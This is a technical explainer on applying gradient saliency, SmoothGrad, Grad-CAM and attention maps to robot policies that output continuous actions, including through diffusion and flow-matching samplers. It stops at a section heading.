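# Gradient Saliency and SmoothGrad for the Continuous Actions of Robot Policies

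## Image-to-action policies and what a gradient map measures

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that maps camera images to a robot's motor commands. To find which parts of an image the network depends on, gradient saliency estimates, for each pixel, how much a slight change in that pixel would change the command, and displays the estimates as a map over the image. SmoothGrad is a variant that averages the map over noisy copies of the image. Researchers developed both methods for image classifiers, which pick a label from a list, whereas a robot policy outputs a vector of real numbers. Many recent policies also contain attention layers, whose weights give a second map over the same image that can disagree with the gradient map.

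### From pixels to a motor command

When a robot arm has to pick up a cup, for example, its policy receives the current camera images and the arm's joint readings (proprioception) at each control step, often with a written instruction. It returns seven numbers: three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper's opening. Such a vector is called a continuous action. The arm carries it out, the cameras take new images, and the policy runs again.

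Many current policies predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions, all at once. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, in which the policy takes images, joint state and an instruction and outputs a chunk, and the robot executes only the first part of it before the policy predicts again. In one of the paper's simulated set-ups, the robot acts ten times a second and executes five actions per chunk, so the policy receives new camera images every half second.

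A direct-regression policy computes the action in a single pass and always gives the same action for the same input. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls such a policy deterministic, in contrast to a stochastic policy, which maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. In a Gaussian policy, which is a simple stochastic policy, the network predicts the mean of a bell curve for each component of the action. If the width of the curve is constant, only the mean varies with the image. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to replace a distance between distributions with the squared difference between the predicted mean actions. For a gradient map, one can treat such a policy as a regression of the mean.

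Diffusion and flow-matching policies instead start from random noise in the shape of an action chunk and refine it over several steps, using the images to guide each step. The resulting actions therefore depend on the initial noise as well as the scene. π0.5, a robot policy that appears throughout the literature on this subject, uses flow matching. In the experiments in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), it refines a chunk of 50 actions in ten steps. π0.5 is also a vision-language-action (VLA) model, meaning a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. Some VLA models produce continuous actions by flow matching, as π0.5 does, while others generate actions piece by piece, as a language model generates text.

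### The derivative of an action with respect to a pixel

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and raising the red value of one pixel on the cup's handle by 0.01 increases the hand's forward displacement by 0.002 millimetres. The ratio is 0.2 millimetres per unit of red. The derivative of the displacement with respect to that red value is the limit of this ratio as the change in red approaches zero.

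The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives, one for every pair of an action component and a pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so a seven-component action gives a Jacobian of 7 rows and 150,528 columns, a little over a million derivatives. A chunk of 50 such actions gives 350 rows. These are too many maps to inspect individually, so the analyst first computes a single number from the action vector, the action score, and differentiates that. The choice of score matters a good deal, but for now let the score s be the forward displacement alone. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, then computes the derivatives of s with respect to all 150,528 values in one backward pass.

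The map itself goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They worked with a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object and wanted to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. They began with an easy case. If the score were a linear function of the image,

S(I) = w · I + b,

the size of each weight in w would give the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of this approximation are the derivatives of S at I₀. Vanilla gradient saliency, as people now call it, is the size of those derivatives, drawn at the position of each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues also gave a second reading: the bright pixels are the ones that need the least change to affect the score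 the most. They credited an earlier use of a similar technique, in Bayesian classification, to Baehrens and colleagues.

We would expect such pixels to lie on the object, and there was some evidence that they do. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to seed a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, but they had trained their network without any labels for object location. The result was partly due to the segmentation step, which they added because a saliency map may cover only the most discriminative part of an object. This can also happen with robot policies, so a map that highlights the rim of a cup but not its body is not a sign of a fault.

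The derivation works for any output S that varies smoothly with the image, not only a class score. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) soon applied the same formula to game-playing agents. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) defines this Jacobian saliency as the absolute derivative of a function of the policy's output with respect to each input feature. For a robot arm, that function is the action score.

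### Colour channels and signs

A colour pixel has three derivatives, which must be combined into a single value for the map. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude, which is 0.05 if the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01. Adding the magnitudes gives 0.08, and taking the Euclidean length of the triple gives about 0.055. These methods rank most pixels similarly, but a numerical comparison between two policies should use the same one for both.

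Adding the derivatives with their signs gives −0.02, which means that brightening the pixel equally in all three channels would make the hand reach slightly less far. A signed map therefore shows the direction in which the action would move, which an absolute map discards. But derivatives of opposite sign cancel, so a pixel with 0.05 in red and −0.05 in green shows up as zero even though its colour matters. The sign depends on contrast as well as on the object, so a white cup on a dark table and a dark cup on a white table could produce opposite signs along the same edge while the arm behaves identically.

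The absolute map is usually better for locating the relevant pixels. It also lets one summarize a region by its gradient share, which is the gradient magnitude inside the region divided by the total over the image. Contributions from different actions can still cancel if one takes the absolute value after summing over the possible actions, as Xing and colleagues do in their gradient maps.

### Small changes and large ones

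The map supports predictions of the form

s(I₀ + δ) ≈ s(I₀) + w · δ,

where δ is a change to the image so small that the network behaves almost linearly over it. Removing the cup is a large change, and the approximation may fail in either direction.

A gradient map can be dark over an object that the policy uses. For example, a policy might add up the evidence for a cup in the image to get a total E, then move the hand forward 20 millimetres if E is at least 1, and proportionally less if E is smaller. With a cup in plain view, E might be 3. Slightly changing any cup pixel leaves E well above 1 and the displacement at 20 millimetres, so the gradient over the cup is exactly zero. But if someone takes the cup away, E drops to 0 and the hand stops. A map can also be bright at a pixel that barely affects the output. If the output varies with a pixel value x as s = 0.01 sin(100x), its slope at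 x = 0 is 1, which would look bright next to slopes of 0.1 elsewhere, but no value of x moves the output by more than 0.01. Both functions are invented, and experiments with larger changes to the image are needed to find out how closely trained policies resemble either one.

Moving the cup is even further from what the gradient measures, which is how the action responds to a small change in each pixel. If the cup slides five centimetres to the left, thousands of pixels change together by large amounts, some from cup to table and others from table to cup.

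Another problem with gradients is that following them tends to lead away from realistic images, as Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The tiny change with the greatest effect on the output may not correspond to anything that could happen in front of a camera. They instead blur a small patch, which they describe as removing information from that place, and record how much the policy's output changes. They note that the result approximates a derivative in the direction of the blur. Unlike the gradient, which covers infinitesimal changes in every direction, the blur makes a visible change in only one. Masking tests, which replace a region and measure how far the action moves, have their own difficulty, since a grey square put in place of an object adds new edges and a new colour.

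### Attention weights

Unlike gradient maps, attention maps come from weights that the model computes while producing an action. In a typical VLA model, the vision part cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The instruction and the actions being generated are also represented as tokens. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from others. The layer scores each candidate token by comparing it with the gathering token, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then adds up transformed versions of the candidate tokens, each multiplied by its weight. An attention map shows the weights from the action tokens to the image patches, and a region's attention share is the fraction of the weight on image tokens that falls on that region.

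As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, stress, the weight is one of two factors. The output of the layer is

y = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + …,

where α is the weight of a token and f(x) its transformed content. A large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing.

Two tokens are enough to show it. Let one cover a patch of tablecloth and the other the handle of the cup:

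| Token | Attention weight | Transformed content | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablecloth | 0.9 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Handle | 0.1 | (2, −1) | (0.2, −0.1) |

The output is (0.2, −0.1), and all of it comes from the handle. Suppose also that the tablecloth token gets its weight from its position in the image, and that its transformed content stays at zero whatever the patch shows. Then repainting the tablecloth would not change the output, even though an attention map would show nine tenths of the weight on that patch.

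This result depends on the supposition about position. If the weight depended on the cloth's pattern, a new pattern could raise or lower the handle's weight and so change the action. Even under this supposition, deleting the cloth token would change the action, because softmax would then assign the handle a weight of 1 and the output would become (2, −1). A token's presence can therefore affect the action even when its content does not.

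Real networks behave much like the example. Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT, a language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token between paragraphs received large attention weights but had short transformed vectors. Across the model, weight and length were negatively correlated for this token (−0.69) and almost unrelated for ordinary words (−0.06). Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found attention sinks among the image tokens of models that answer questions about pictures. These tokens lay mostly in the background, and their positions stayed the same whichever word the model was processing. Blocking them barely affected performance, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it markedly. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that the value vectors of such tokens, which carry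 their content, are much smaller than those of other image tokens.

Robot policies show similar concentrations. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that the 12 most attended patches took 31.9 percent of its policy's attention to the images, and interprets them as sinks. That interpretation is plausible given the work on other models, but the percentage alone is not enough to show it. In π0.5, the token that marks the start of the input receives much attention and has a small value vector, as sinks typically do. When Zheng and colleagues set that vector to zero, the success rate on five simulated tasks rose by 13.2 percentage points in one run and by 6.0 in another. A small value vector therefore suggests, but does not establish, that a token has little effect.

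Later layers may also amplify or discard what an attention layer has gathered. Image tokens exchange information too, so deep in the network the token at the cup's position may hold information about the table, and attention to it is no longer attention to the cup alone. The gradient avoids these problems because it is computed from the action score back to the pixels through every layer, so it accounts for both the content of the tokens and any change in the attention weights. In the tablecloth example, it is exactly zero on the cloth. But it was also zero on the cup in the 20-millimetre reach example, where the policy plainly used the cup.

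Zhang and colleagues argue that attention analysis of VLA models shows where a model focuses but not whether the action requires that region. *Look Before Acting* (2026) similarly argues that attention maps do not quantify how much the predicted action depends on a region. A region is attended but unused if it receives high attention but changing its content does not change the action. High attention with a faint or scattered gradient may mean that a region is unused, but it could also mean that the policy relies on the region so firmly that small changes make no difference, so telling these cases apart requires further evidence.

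## How a directly predicted action becomes a saliency map

A region can look faint in a gradient map only because the analyst differentiated an unsuitable number. An image classifier has a score for each label, and a policy that picks moves from a list has one for each move. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018), for example, heatmaps show which image regions most affect the probability of a move such as "forward" or "left". A policy that returns a vector of real numbers has no such score, so the analyst has to construct one.

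Suppose the policy computes its action a = (a₁, …, aₘ) in a single pass. For simplicity, let each pixel p have one grey value xₚ, and so a single column Jₚ in the Jacobian. If the action score s is a smooth function g of the action, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂xₚ = v · Jₚ, with v = (∂g/∂a₁, …, ∂g/∂aₘ).

The vector v is the same for every pixel, so choosing a score means choosing a direction in the space of actions. A pixel's brightness depends on how far changing it moves the action along v, so a pixel is black if changing it moves the action only at right angles to v, however large the movement.

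### Components, directions and norms

The simplest score is a single component, s = aᵢ. It suits specific questions, such as which pixels affect the gripper just before it closes. But single-component maps depend on the choice of coordinate axes. For example, changing a pixel might move the hand by 0.4 along the x axis and not at all along y. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the same change would move the hand by 0.28 along each. The pixel would then be darker in the x map and brighter in the y map, although the robot's behavior would be the same.

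A projection on a fixed direction, s = u · a, avoids this if the unit vector u has a physical meaning. For example, u could point from the hand to the cup. It could also follow the difference between an action that reaches for the cup and one that reaches for a bowl, so that the map shows which pixels influence the choice between them. Summing all the components is also a projection, on the direction (1, 1, …, 1), but this direction is rarely a good choice because it adds metres to radians and because a column such as (0.3, −0.3) sums to zero.

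When no direction is special, the analyst can plot the norm of each column,

‖Jₚ‖ = √(J₁ₚ² + … + Jₘₚ²).

The norm ‖Jₚ‖ is the largest value that v · Jₚ can take for any unit vector v, so every pixel with a first-order effect on the action appears in the map. Rotating the action axes leaves the norm unchanged. However, the map no longer shows what kind of movement a pixel causes. It is also not the gradient of any single score, because each pixel has its own maximizing direction v. Computing the map exactly takes one backward pass per action component, which is 7 passes for a single seven-component action and 350 for a chunk of 50.

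Random projections reduce the computation needed for long action chunks. The analyst draws a random vector r whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and differentiates r · a. The products rᵢrⱼ average to zero for i ≠ j and to one for i = j, so the expected value of (r · Jₚ)² is ‖Jₚ‖². The analyst averages these squares over K draws and takes the square root. Averaging the signed gradients instead would give a map that tends to zero everywhere. With Gaussian entries, the relative standard error of the averaged square is √(2/K). For 50 draws this is 20 percent, or about 10 percent after the square root, which may be acceptable for a chunk of 350 numbers. For a single action of seven numbers, the exact calculation is faster and more accurate.

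### Projecting an action on its own direction

It is tempting to use the direction of the predicted action itself, because this gives one map per image and requires no decision about axes. The score is

s = a · â, where â = a/‖a‖.

But a · a/‖a‖ is just ‖a‖, the length of the action, and its derivative at each pixel is â · Jₚ. Holding â constant during backpropagation, with an operation called stop-gradient, makes no difference. By the product rule, the full derivative of a · â is

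â · Jₚ + a · ∂â/∂xₚ.

Because â has fixed length, any small change in it is perpendicular to â, and therefore to a. The second term is therefore zero even without the stop-gradient. In either case, the map shows which pixels change the action's length, and pixels that affect only its direction score zero.

Suppose a robot's hand is about to move 0.10 metres forward and not sideways, so a = (0.10, 0). One pixel has the Jacobian column (0.2, 0) and another has (0, 0.6). Projecting these columns onto the action's own direction, (1, 0), gives 0.2 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. The second pixel is therefore black in the own-direction map, even though it has three times the influence of the first, with a column norm of 0.6 against 0.2.

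A small finite change gives the same result. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 changes the action to (0.102, 0), which is 2 millimetres longer. Raising the second by 0.01 changes it to (0.10, 0.006). The length grows by less than 0.2 millimetres, but the hand ends up 6 millimetres to the side and its path turns by about 3.4 degrees. For a gripper closing on a narrow handle, the sideways error could well be more serious.

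The own-direction score remains reasonable for questions about how far or how fast the robot moves. It becomes unstable when the robot is barely moving, because the direction of a tiny action can change a lot from one image to the next. Plotting the score next to the column norm is a useful check. The squared norm is the sum of (â · Jₚ)² and the squared turning effect, so where the norm exceeds the score's absolute value, the pixel turns the action.

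The same algebra can also appear in methods that don't produce saliency maps. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) trains a diffusion policy whose internal image features shift while the policy refines an action. The shift follows the transposed Jacobian of the policy's noise prediction (its estimate of the noise still present in the action), multiplied by the noise prediction. This product is the gradient of half the squared length of the prediction, so it has no component along feature changes that, to first order, only rotate the prediction.

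### The log-likelihood of an action

A policy that outputs a probability distribution seems to offer something closer to a class score, namely the log-likelihood of some action a*. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and a constant width σ,

log p(a*) = −‖a* − μ‖²/(2σ²) + constant,

and its derivative at each pixel is

(a* − μ) · Jₚ/σ²,

where Jₚ now holds the derivatives of the mean.

If a* is the policy's own mean action, which is usually the one the robot executes, a* − μ is zero and so is the whole map. This happens because the bell curve is flat at its peak. With a* held fixed as the image changes, a very small shift of the curve in any direction leaves the likelihood at a* unchanged to first order. In a classifier, however, the log-probability of the top label still has a slope, because that label's probability can rise as the others fall. The slope disappears only as the probability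 approaches one.

If a* comes from a human demonstration, the map is generally not zero, but the policy's error determines the direction. The table continues the example above with μ = (0.10, 0) and σ = 0.05:

| Action score | Pixel with column (0.2, 0) | Pixel with column (0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on the action's own direction | 0.2 | 0 |
| Norm of the column | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Log-likelihood of the mean action (0.10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
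| Log-likelihood of a demonstrated action (0.12, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood of a demonstrated action (0.10, 0.01) | 0 | 2.4 |

The last two rows describe the same network and image. Only the first pixel is bright if the demonstrator reached slightly further than the policy, and only the second if the demonstrator reached slightly to the side. The map shows which pixels would correct the error, which is useful for debugging, but it doesn't show which pixels produce the action. It also gets fainter as the policy imitates better, although the usual rescaling of each map to full brightness hides this.

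If the width of the Gaussian also varies with the image, the map at the mean action need not be zero, but it shows only the pixels that make the distribution wider or narrower. If a* is a random sample from the policy, the gradient is a random projection of the kind described earlier, so a single map depends partly on which action was sampled.

### Metres, radians and the gripper

The column norm adds squares of quantities with different units. Suppose a pixel's column holds 0.002 metres of displacement, 0.01 radians of rotation and 0.1 of the gripper's full opening. The norm is about 0.1, and nearly all of it comes from the gripper. If the displacement is in millimetres instead, the first entry becomes 2 and accounts for nearly all of the norm. Changing only this unit would turn a map of what drives the gripper into a map of what drives the hand.

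The usual remedy is to divide each component by its standard deviation dᵢ over the training data and to plot

√((J₁ₚ/d₁)² + … + (Jₘₚ/dₘ)²).

If the standard deviations are 0.01 metres, 0.1 radians and 0.5 of the opening, the scaled entries are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and the norm is 0.3. This scaling measures each effect relative to the variation in the robot's normal movements. The method fails for a component that hardly varied in the data, such as a wrist rotation that the task never needed, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates its scaled entry. A lower limit on dᵢ prevents this.

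Many policies already work in scaled units. For its experiments on a real arm, *Act to See, See to Act* normalizes each action dimension to between −1 and 1. Differentiating the network's raw output then gives derivatives in these units. A single extreme movement in the training data can widen a component's range, which makes its derivatives smaller and its map darker. The normalization can also move the zero point. If forward displacement ranges from −0.02 to 0.10 metres, a hand at rest has a normalized value of about −0.67, so the action's "own direction" in these units is no longer the direction in which the hand moves. Column norms depend on the scale but not on the zero point.

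For a policy that outputs joint torques, statistics are a poor guide to importance, because the same torque can move the hand far at one joint and barely at another. In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2023) applied each joint's torque separately in a model of the arm and weighted that joint's map by how far the hand moved per unit of torque. This gives every joint a common unit, the movement of the hand. But the weights ignore direction, so if a pixel made the shoulder push the hand forward and the elbow pull it back by the same amount, the weighted sum would be large even though the hand stayed still. Multiplying the Jacobian by the full table of signed torque-to-hand derivatives would capture this cancellation.

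Kim and Choi computed their maps with three methods other than plain pixel gradients. Two of them, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Relative Attributing Propagation, use relevance propagation, which distributes an output's value backwards through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. The third, guided backpropagation, discards negative gradients on the way back, and Kim and Choi multiplied its result by the input to make it comparable with the others. Class scores in these methods are not supposed to be negative, but torques can be, and relevance from positive and negative torques would partly cancel when added. Kim and Choi therefore took the absolute value of each negative output and flipped the signs of the weights leading to it, which preserves the amount of relevance.

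Kim and Choi tested simulated arms on reaching, inserting a peg and opening a door, and a real Baxter robot on reaching. The policies succeeded even though the maps gave high relevance to places that seemed unrelated to the task, such as a point on top of the desk during peg insertion. In the door task, such places received the highest relevance. Kim and Choi concluded that a policy does not have to rely on task-relevant image features to complete a task. The maps could also be read differently, because relevance propagation divides up the value of the output. A feature that is the same in every image can therefore receive a large share for supplying a constant part of the torque. A gradient at the same place would instead measure how much the torque would change if the feature changed.

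The joint readings also accounted for much of the relevance. The image's share was roughly 60 percent in peg insertion but only 20 percent in simulated reaching, 30 percent in door opening and 35 percent on the Baxter. It was highest at the start of a movement and fell as the arm approached the target. Scaling the map to full brightness at every step would hide that decline, so it helps to report the total size of the gradient alongside the map.

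### Averaging over an action chunk

An action chunk adds a second way for effects to cancel. Averaging the forward displacement over all T actions in the chunk gives a map with the values

(J₁ₚ + … + J_Tₚ)/T,

where each term is now the derivative of the displacement at one time step. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the displacement by 0.3 in each of the first 25 actions and lowers it by 0.3 in each of the next 25. The hand sets off faster and slows down earlier, but arrives at the same place. The average is zero, whereas the norm over the 50 derivatives is about 2.1.

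The average correctly shows that the pixel has no effect on the net movement, which is the sum of the displacements. But it is unsuitable for finding what affects the path or the timing. For that, the analyst can take the norm over the time steps or draw separate maps for early and late actions.

The robot may also discard part of the chunk, so a score for explaining what it did should cover only the actions it carried out. In *See like a Robot*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) extended π0.5 with a map of 3D coordinates measured from the robot's hand. Their policy predicts 50 actions and executes 25 before predicting again. In the example above, averaging over the 25 executed actions would give 0.3 instead of zero. Lee and colleagues combined an analysis of action sensitivity with masking, and report that their policy relies more on the coordinates of the target object and the robot than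 on those of the background.

### Grad-CAM maps of continuous actions

Several researchers have explained continuous actions with Grad-CAM, which differentiates the score with respect to a convolutional layer's feature maps instead of the pixels. A feature map Aₖ is a coarse grid that records where in the image the layer detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the score over all positions in the grid to get a weight αₖ for each feature map, and then computes

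max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

The result is a coarse heatmap, which the analyst enlarges to the size of the image. The same chain rule applies to the action score as before, so the zeros derived above also occur here. For example, every αₖ is zero when the score is the log-likelihood of a fixed-width Gaussian at its own mean.

The max(0, …) step, which discards negative values, is also a problem for continuous actions. In a classifier, a negative value usually means that a region counts against the label, which is some reason to leave it out. For a hand displacement, a negative value means that a region shifts the prediction in the opposite direction. If the positive axis points left, regions that shift the predicted displacement left are bright and those that shift it right are black. Reversing the axis swaps them. Applying Grad-CAM to both s and −s recovers the discarded regions.

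In *Habitat 2.0*, Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) applied the standard procedure to a simulated household robot that picks up objects. Its policy had four continuous outputs, three for the displacement of the hand and one for grabbing. They computed a heatmap for each output and then averaged the three displacement heatmaps. Averaging the displacements before computing a heatmap would have allowed opposite effects on different axes to cancel. In three scenes, with cameras on the head and on the arm, the heatmaps consistently highlighted the joints of the robot's arm.

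Szot and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to track its arm, but they warn that inferences from saliency maps have many problems and call the analysis a "speculative starting point for further investigation". Their caution is appropriate because the policy also received joint readings, which gave it another way to locate the arm. They also trained other policies with the arm present but invisible to the cameras, which comes closer to a test. But a policy trained without seeing its arm can learn to act without that information, so the comparison cannot establish whether the original policy used what its heatmaps highlighted.

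*Perception Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combines camera encoders from separately trained policies without further training. It uses Grad-CAM, with the log-likelihood of the action in the training data as the score, to explain why this works better than an earlier method. The example is a cube-lifting task with changed camera positions, on which the combined policy succeeded in 93 percent of trials and the earlier method in 36 percent. In the view from the hand, the combined policy's heatmap lay on the cube, while the earlier method's lay on the desk. Jian and colleagues conclude that their policy performs better because it attends to the crucial regions.

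Using the score weakens that comparison. At a demonstrated action, each policy's error determines the direction in action space along which its map measures sensitivity, and two policies with such different success rates probably make different errors. If one is wrong about height and the other about sideways position, their heatmaps could differ even if the same regions controlled the same components in both. The policies of Jian and colleagues output a mixture of several Gaussians, so the derivation for a single Gaussian does not apply exactly. The map can also highlight regions that shift probability from one Gaussian to another, but within each Gaussian the error still weights the derivatives of the mean. Using a norm, or a projection on the same fixed direction for both policies, would have made the comparison cleaner.

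A spatial softmax in the encoder can interfere with Grad-CAM. This layer is common in robot policies, including those of Jian and colleagues. It applies softmax to the values in each feature map and outputs the average position under the resulting weights. If three positions at −1, 0 and 1 have weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the output is 0, and its derivatives with respect to the three feature values are −0.25, 0 and 0.25, which average to zero. The average is zero for any weights, because adding the same amount to every value in the feature map leaves the softmax unchanged. Grad-CAM applied directly before a spatial softmax therefore gives αₖ = 0 for every feature map, whatever the action score. Jian and colleagues took their feature maps from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a standard image network. Further operations follow that layer, so the derivatives may not cancel completely.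 But αₖ may still be a poor measure of how strongly the action depends on a feature's position, which is what the spatial softmax passes on. Pixel gradients avoid this problem because they keep the derivative at each position separate.

*Act to See, See to Act* applied Grad-CAM to the (x, y) output for the robot's end-effector in a task where it pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The heatmaps followed the end-effector's path, both on the camera images and on images decoded from the policy's internal features. Choosing a score is easier with only two outputs, but it still matters whether they represent a position or a displacement. Suppose a policy reads the end-effector's position h and the block's position b from the image and moves the end-effector a tenth of the way to the block. The end-effector's next position is 0.9h + 0.1b, so its current position has nine times the weight of the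 block's. The displacement is 0.1(b − h), which gives the two positions weights of equal size. We should therefore expect the heatmap to be bright at the end-effector when a policy outputs positions, even if the block's position determines where the end-effector goes.

*Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (2024) drew its maps with another gradient-based method, FullGrad, which combines gradient components from throughout the network. The layer that summarizes the image features can affect how concentrated a map looks. In *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026), policies with average or max pooling often produced more diffuse saliency maps on three simulated tasks than policies with a pooling layer designed to preserve location. For average pooling, one possible reason is that it gives every position in a feature map the same derivative, so any concentration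 in the final map has to come from earlier layers.

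## Gradients through diffusion and flow-matching policies

A diffusion or flow-matching policy refines random noise into an action, so its Jacobian depends on both the noise and the image. Computing the Jacobian requires differentiating through the whole sampling procedure.

### Sampling an action from noise

In a flow-matching policy, the network predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which a noisy action chunk should move to become a plausible one. Sampling starts from a draw z of Gaussian noise, so a₀ = z, and takes N Euler steps of size h = 1/N:

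aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + h v(aₖ, x, tₖ),

where x is the image and tₖ is a time that runs from 0 to 1. The last result, a_N, is the action chunk. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, who use nine steps in most of their experiments, write the whole procedure as a deterministic function of the initial noise and the observation. With z fixed, the same image always gives the same action.

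Diffusion policies may add fresh noise at every step. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the update of Diffusion Policy, a widely used example, as

aₖ₋₁ = α(aₖ − γε(aₖ, k, x)) + σₖz,

where ε is the network's estimate of the noise, z is a new draw and α, γ and σₖ are constants for that step. The index counts down, typically from between 10 and 100. Flow-matching policies can use fresh noise too. *π-StepNFT* (2026) describes a sampler that does so while keeping the same distribution of noisy actions at each time. To differentiate such a procedure, the analyst has to store every draw and reuse it, not only the initial one.

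### Differentiating with the noise held fixed

Let Jₖ be the Jacobian of the noisy action aₖ with respect to the image. The initial noise does not depend on the image, so J₀ = 0. Differentiating the Euler step gives

Jₖ₊₁ = (I + h ∂v/∂a) Jₖ + h ∂v/∂x.

The term h ∂v/∂x is the direct effect of the image on the current step. The other term carries forward the image's effect on earlier steps. After N steps, J_N replaces the single-pass Jacobian, and any of the action scores discussed earlier apply to it.

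Two steps with one pixel x and one action component are enough to see both terms at work. Let v = wx − a and h = 0.5. Then

a₁ = z + 0.5(wx − z) = 0.5z + 0.5wx,

a₂ = a₁ + 0.5(wx − a₁) = 0.25z + 0.75wx.

The full gradient is 0.75w. Differentiating only the last step treats a₁ as a constant and gives 0.5w. The missing 0.25w is the effect of the first step after the second step halves it.

In this example the shortcut only makes the map a third darker, which rescaling would hide. The shortcut changes the pattern when different pixels matter at different steps. If the velocity is w₁x₁ − a in the first step and w₂x₂ − a in the second, the action is 0.25z + 0.25w₁x₁ + 0.5w₂x₂. The last-step map is black at x₁, although that pixel affects the action. Something similar could happen in a real policy, since early steps often settle the coarse movement. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) trains a policy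 to set the coarse action in one large step over 70 percent of the interval and refine it in a second step.

How much the last step misses also depends on how tightly the image determines the action. Suppose that the actions for an image follow a Gaussian with mean m(x) and standard deviation d, in units where the initial noise has a standard deviation of 1, and that the network has learned the exact velocity. With ten steps, the last one alone gives a fraction

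0.01/(0.81d² + 0.01)

of the gradient of m. This is all of it for d = 0, 55 percent for d = 0.1 and 5 percent for d = 0.5. So a last-step map would almost lose the pixels that control a loosely determined component, such as the height at which the hand crosses the table, next to those that control a tightly determined one.

### Memory, time and stability

Backpropagation computes the image gradient without building these Jacobians. It starts from the derivative of the action score at a_N and works back through the steps, adding up each step's contribution. One map therefore takes N forward and N backward evaluations of the network that refines the action. Memory also grows in proportion to N, because backpropagation needs the intermediate values of all N evaluations. Storing only the noisy chunks a₀, a₁, … and recomputing the rest one step at a time avoids most of this growth, but adds roughly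 one forward evaluation per step.

*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) estimates that training through 50 steps takes about 50 times as much computation per iteration as ordinary flow-matching training, which evaluates one step. The estimate is for gradients with respect to the network's weights, but gradients with respect to its inputs pass through the same chain of steps. The paper also describes a less demanding method from image generation, which runs the sampler to a random time without tracking gradients and then differentiates one step. This saves memory, but the sampler must still run up to that time.

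For a VLA model, computation grows more slowly with the number of steps, because the large vision-language part processes the image once and only the smaller action expert runs at every step. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* notes that evaluating the action expert a fifth as often does not make the policy five times faster. The same is true of the backward pass. The gradient contributions of all N steps can be added where the image features enter the action expert, and a single backward pass through the vision-language part then carries the total to the pixels.

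A long chain can also make the gradient unstable, as *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) warns for image generators. In a ten-step sampler, the recurrence passes the first step's contribution through nine factors of the form I + h ∂v/∂a. If each factor multiplied it by 1.5, it would grow 38-fold, and if each multiplied it by 0.5, it would shrink to 0.2 percent. A check for numerical problems that takes little compute is to compare the full gradient with the measured effect of a very small change in the image, using the same noise.

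### Comparing maps across noise draws

In the two-step example, the draw z adds 0.25z to the action but does not affect the gradient, because the velocity is linear. In a trained network, different draws pass through different parts of the velocity field, and one may lead the robot to grasp the cup by its handle while another leads it to grasp the rim. A map from a single draw explains one action that the policy could have produced. Zhao and colleagues describe their gradient maps for π0.5 without mentioning the noise draw or the number of steps they differentiated.

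It is therefore worth computing the map for several draws of the policy's sampling noise with the image unchanged. SmoothGrad instead adds noise to the pixels. If the cup's gradient share over five draws is 0.30, 0.12, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.35, the mean is 0.24, but a single draw could have given half or about one and a half times that. A difference of 0.05 between two policies would then mean little if each were measured with only one draw. Using the same draws for two versions of an image removes some of this variation from the comparison. It helps less when comparing separately trained policies, which may turn the same noise into unrelated actions.

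Averaging signed gradients over the draws estimates the gradient of the mean action. A pixel that moves half the sampled actions left and half right therefore disappears from the saliency map, even though it changes how widely the actions spread. Averaging the gradient magnitudes, or the squared column norms, keeps that pixel in the map.

Another option is to set z to zero and draw a single map. Pan and colleagues found that using zero noise hardly affects how well flow policies perform. Success rates on Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block), a kitchen task and Tool Hang (a precise assembly task) were 97, 99 and 78 percent with zero noise; 97, 99 and 80 percent with random noise; and 95, 97 and 76 percent with the mean of 64 sampled actions. The zero-noise action therefore represents these policies' behavior fairly well. But equally successful actions can have different gradients, so these success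 rates do not justify skipping the other draws.

### Pixels that decide between two modes

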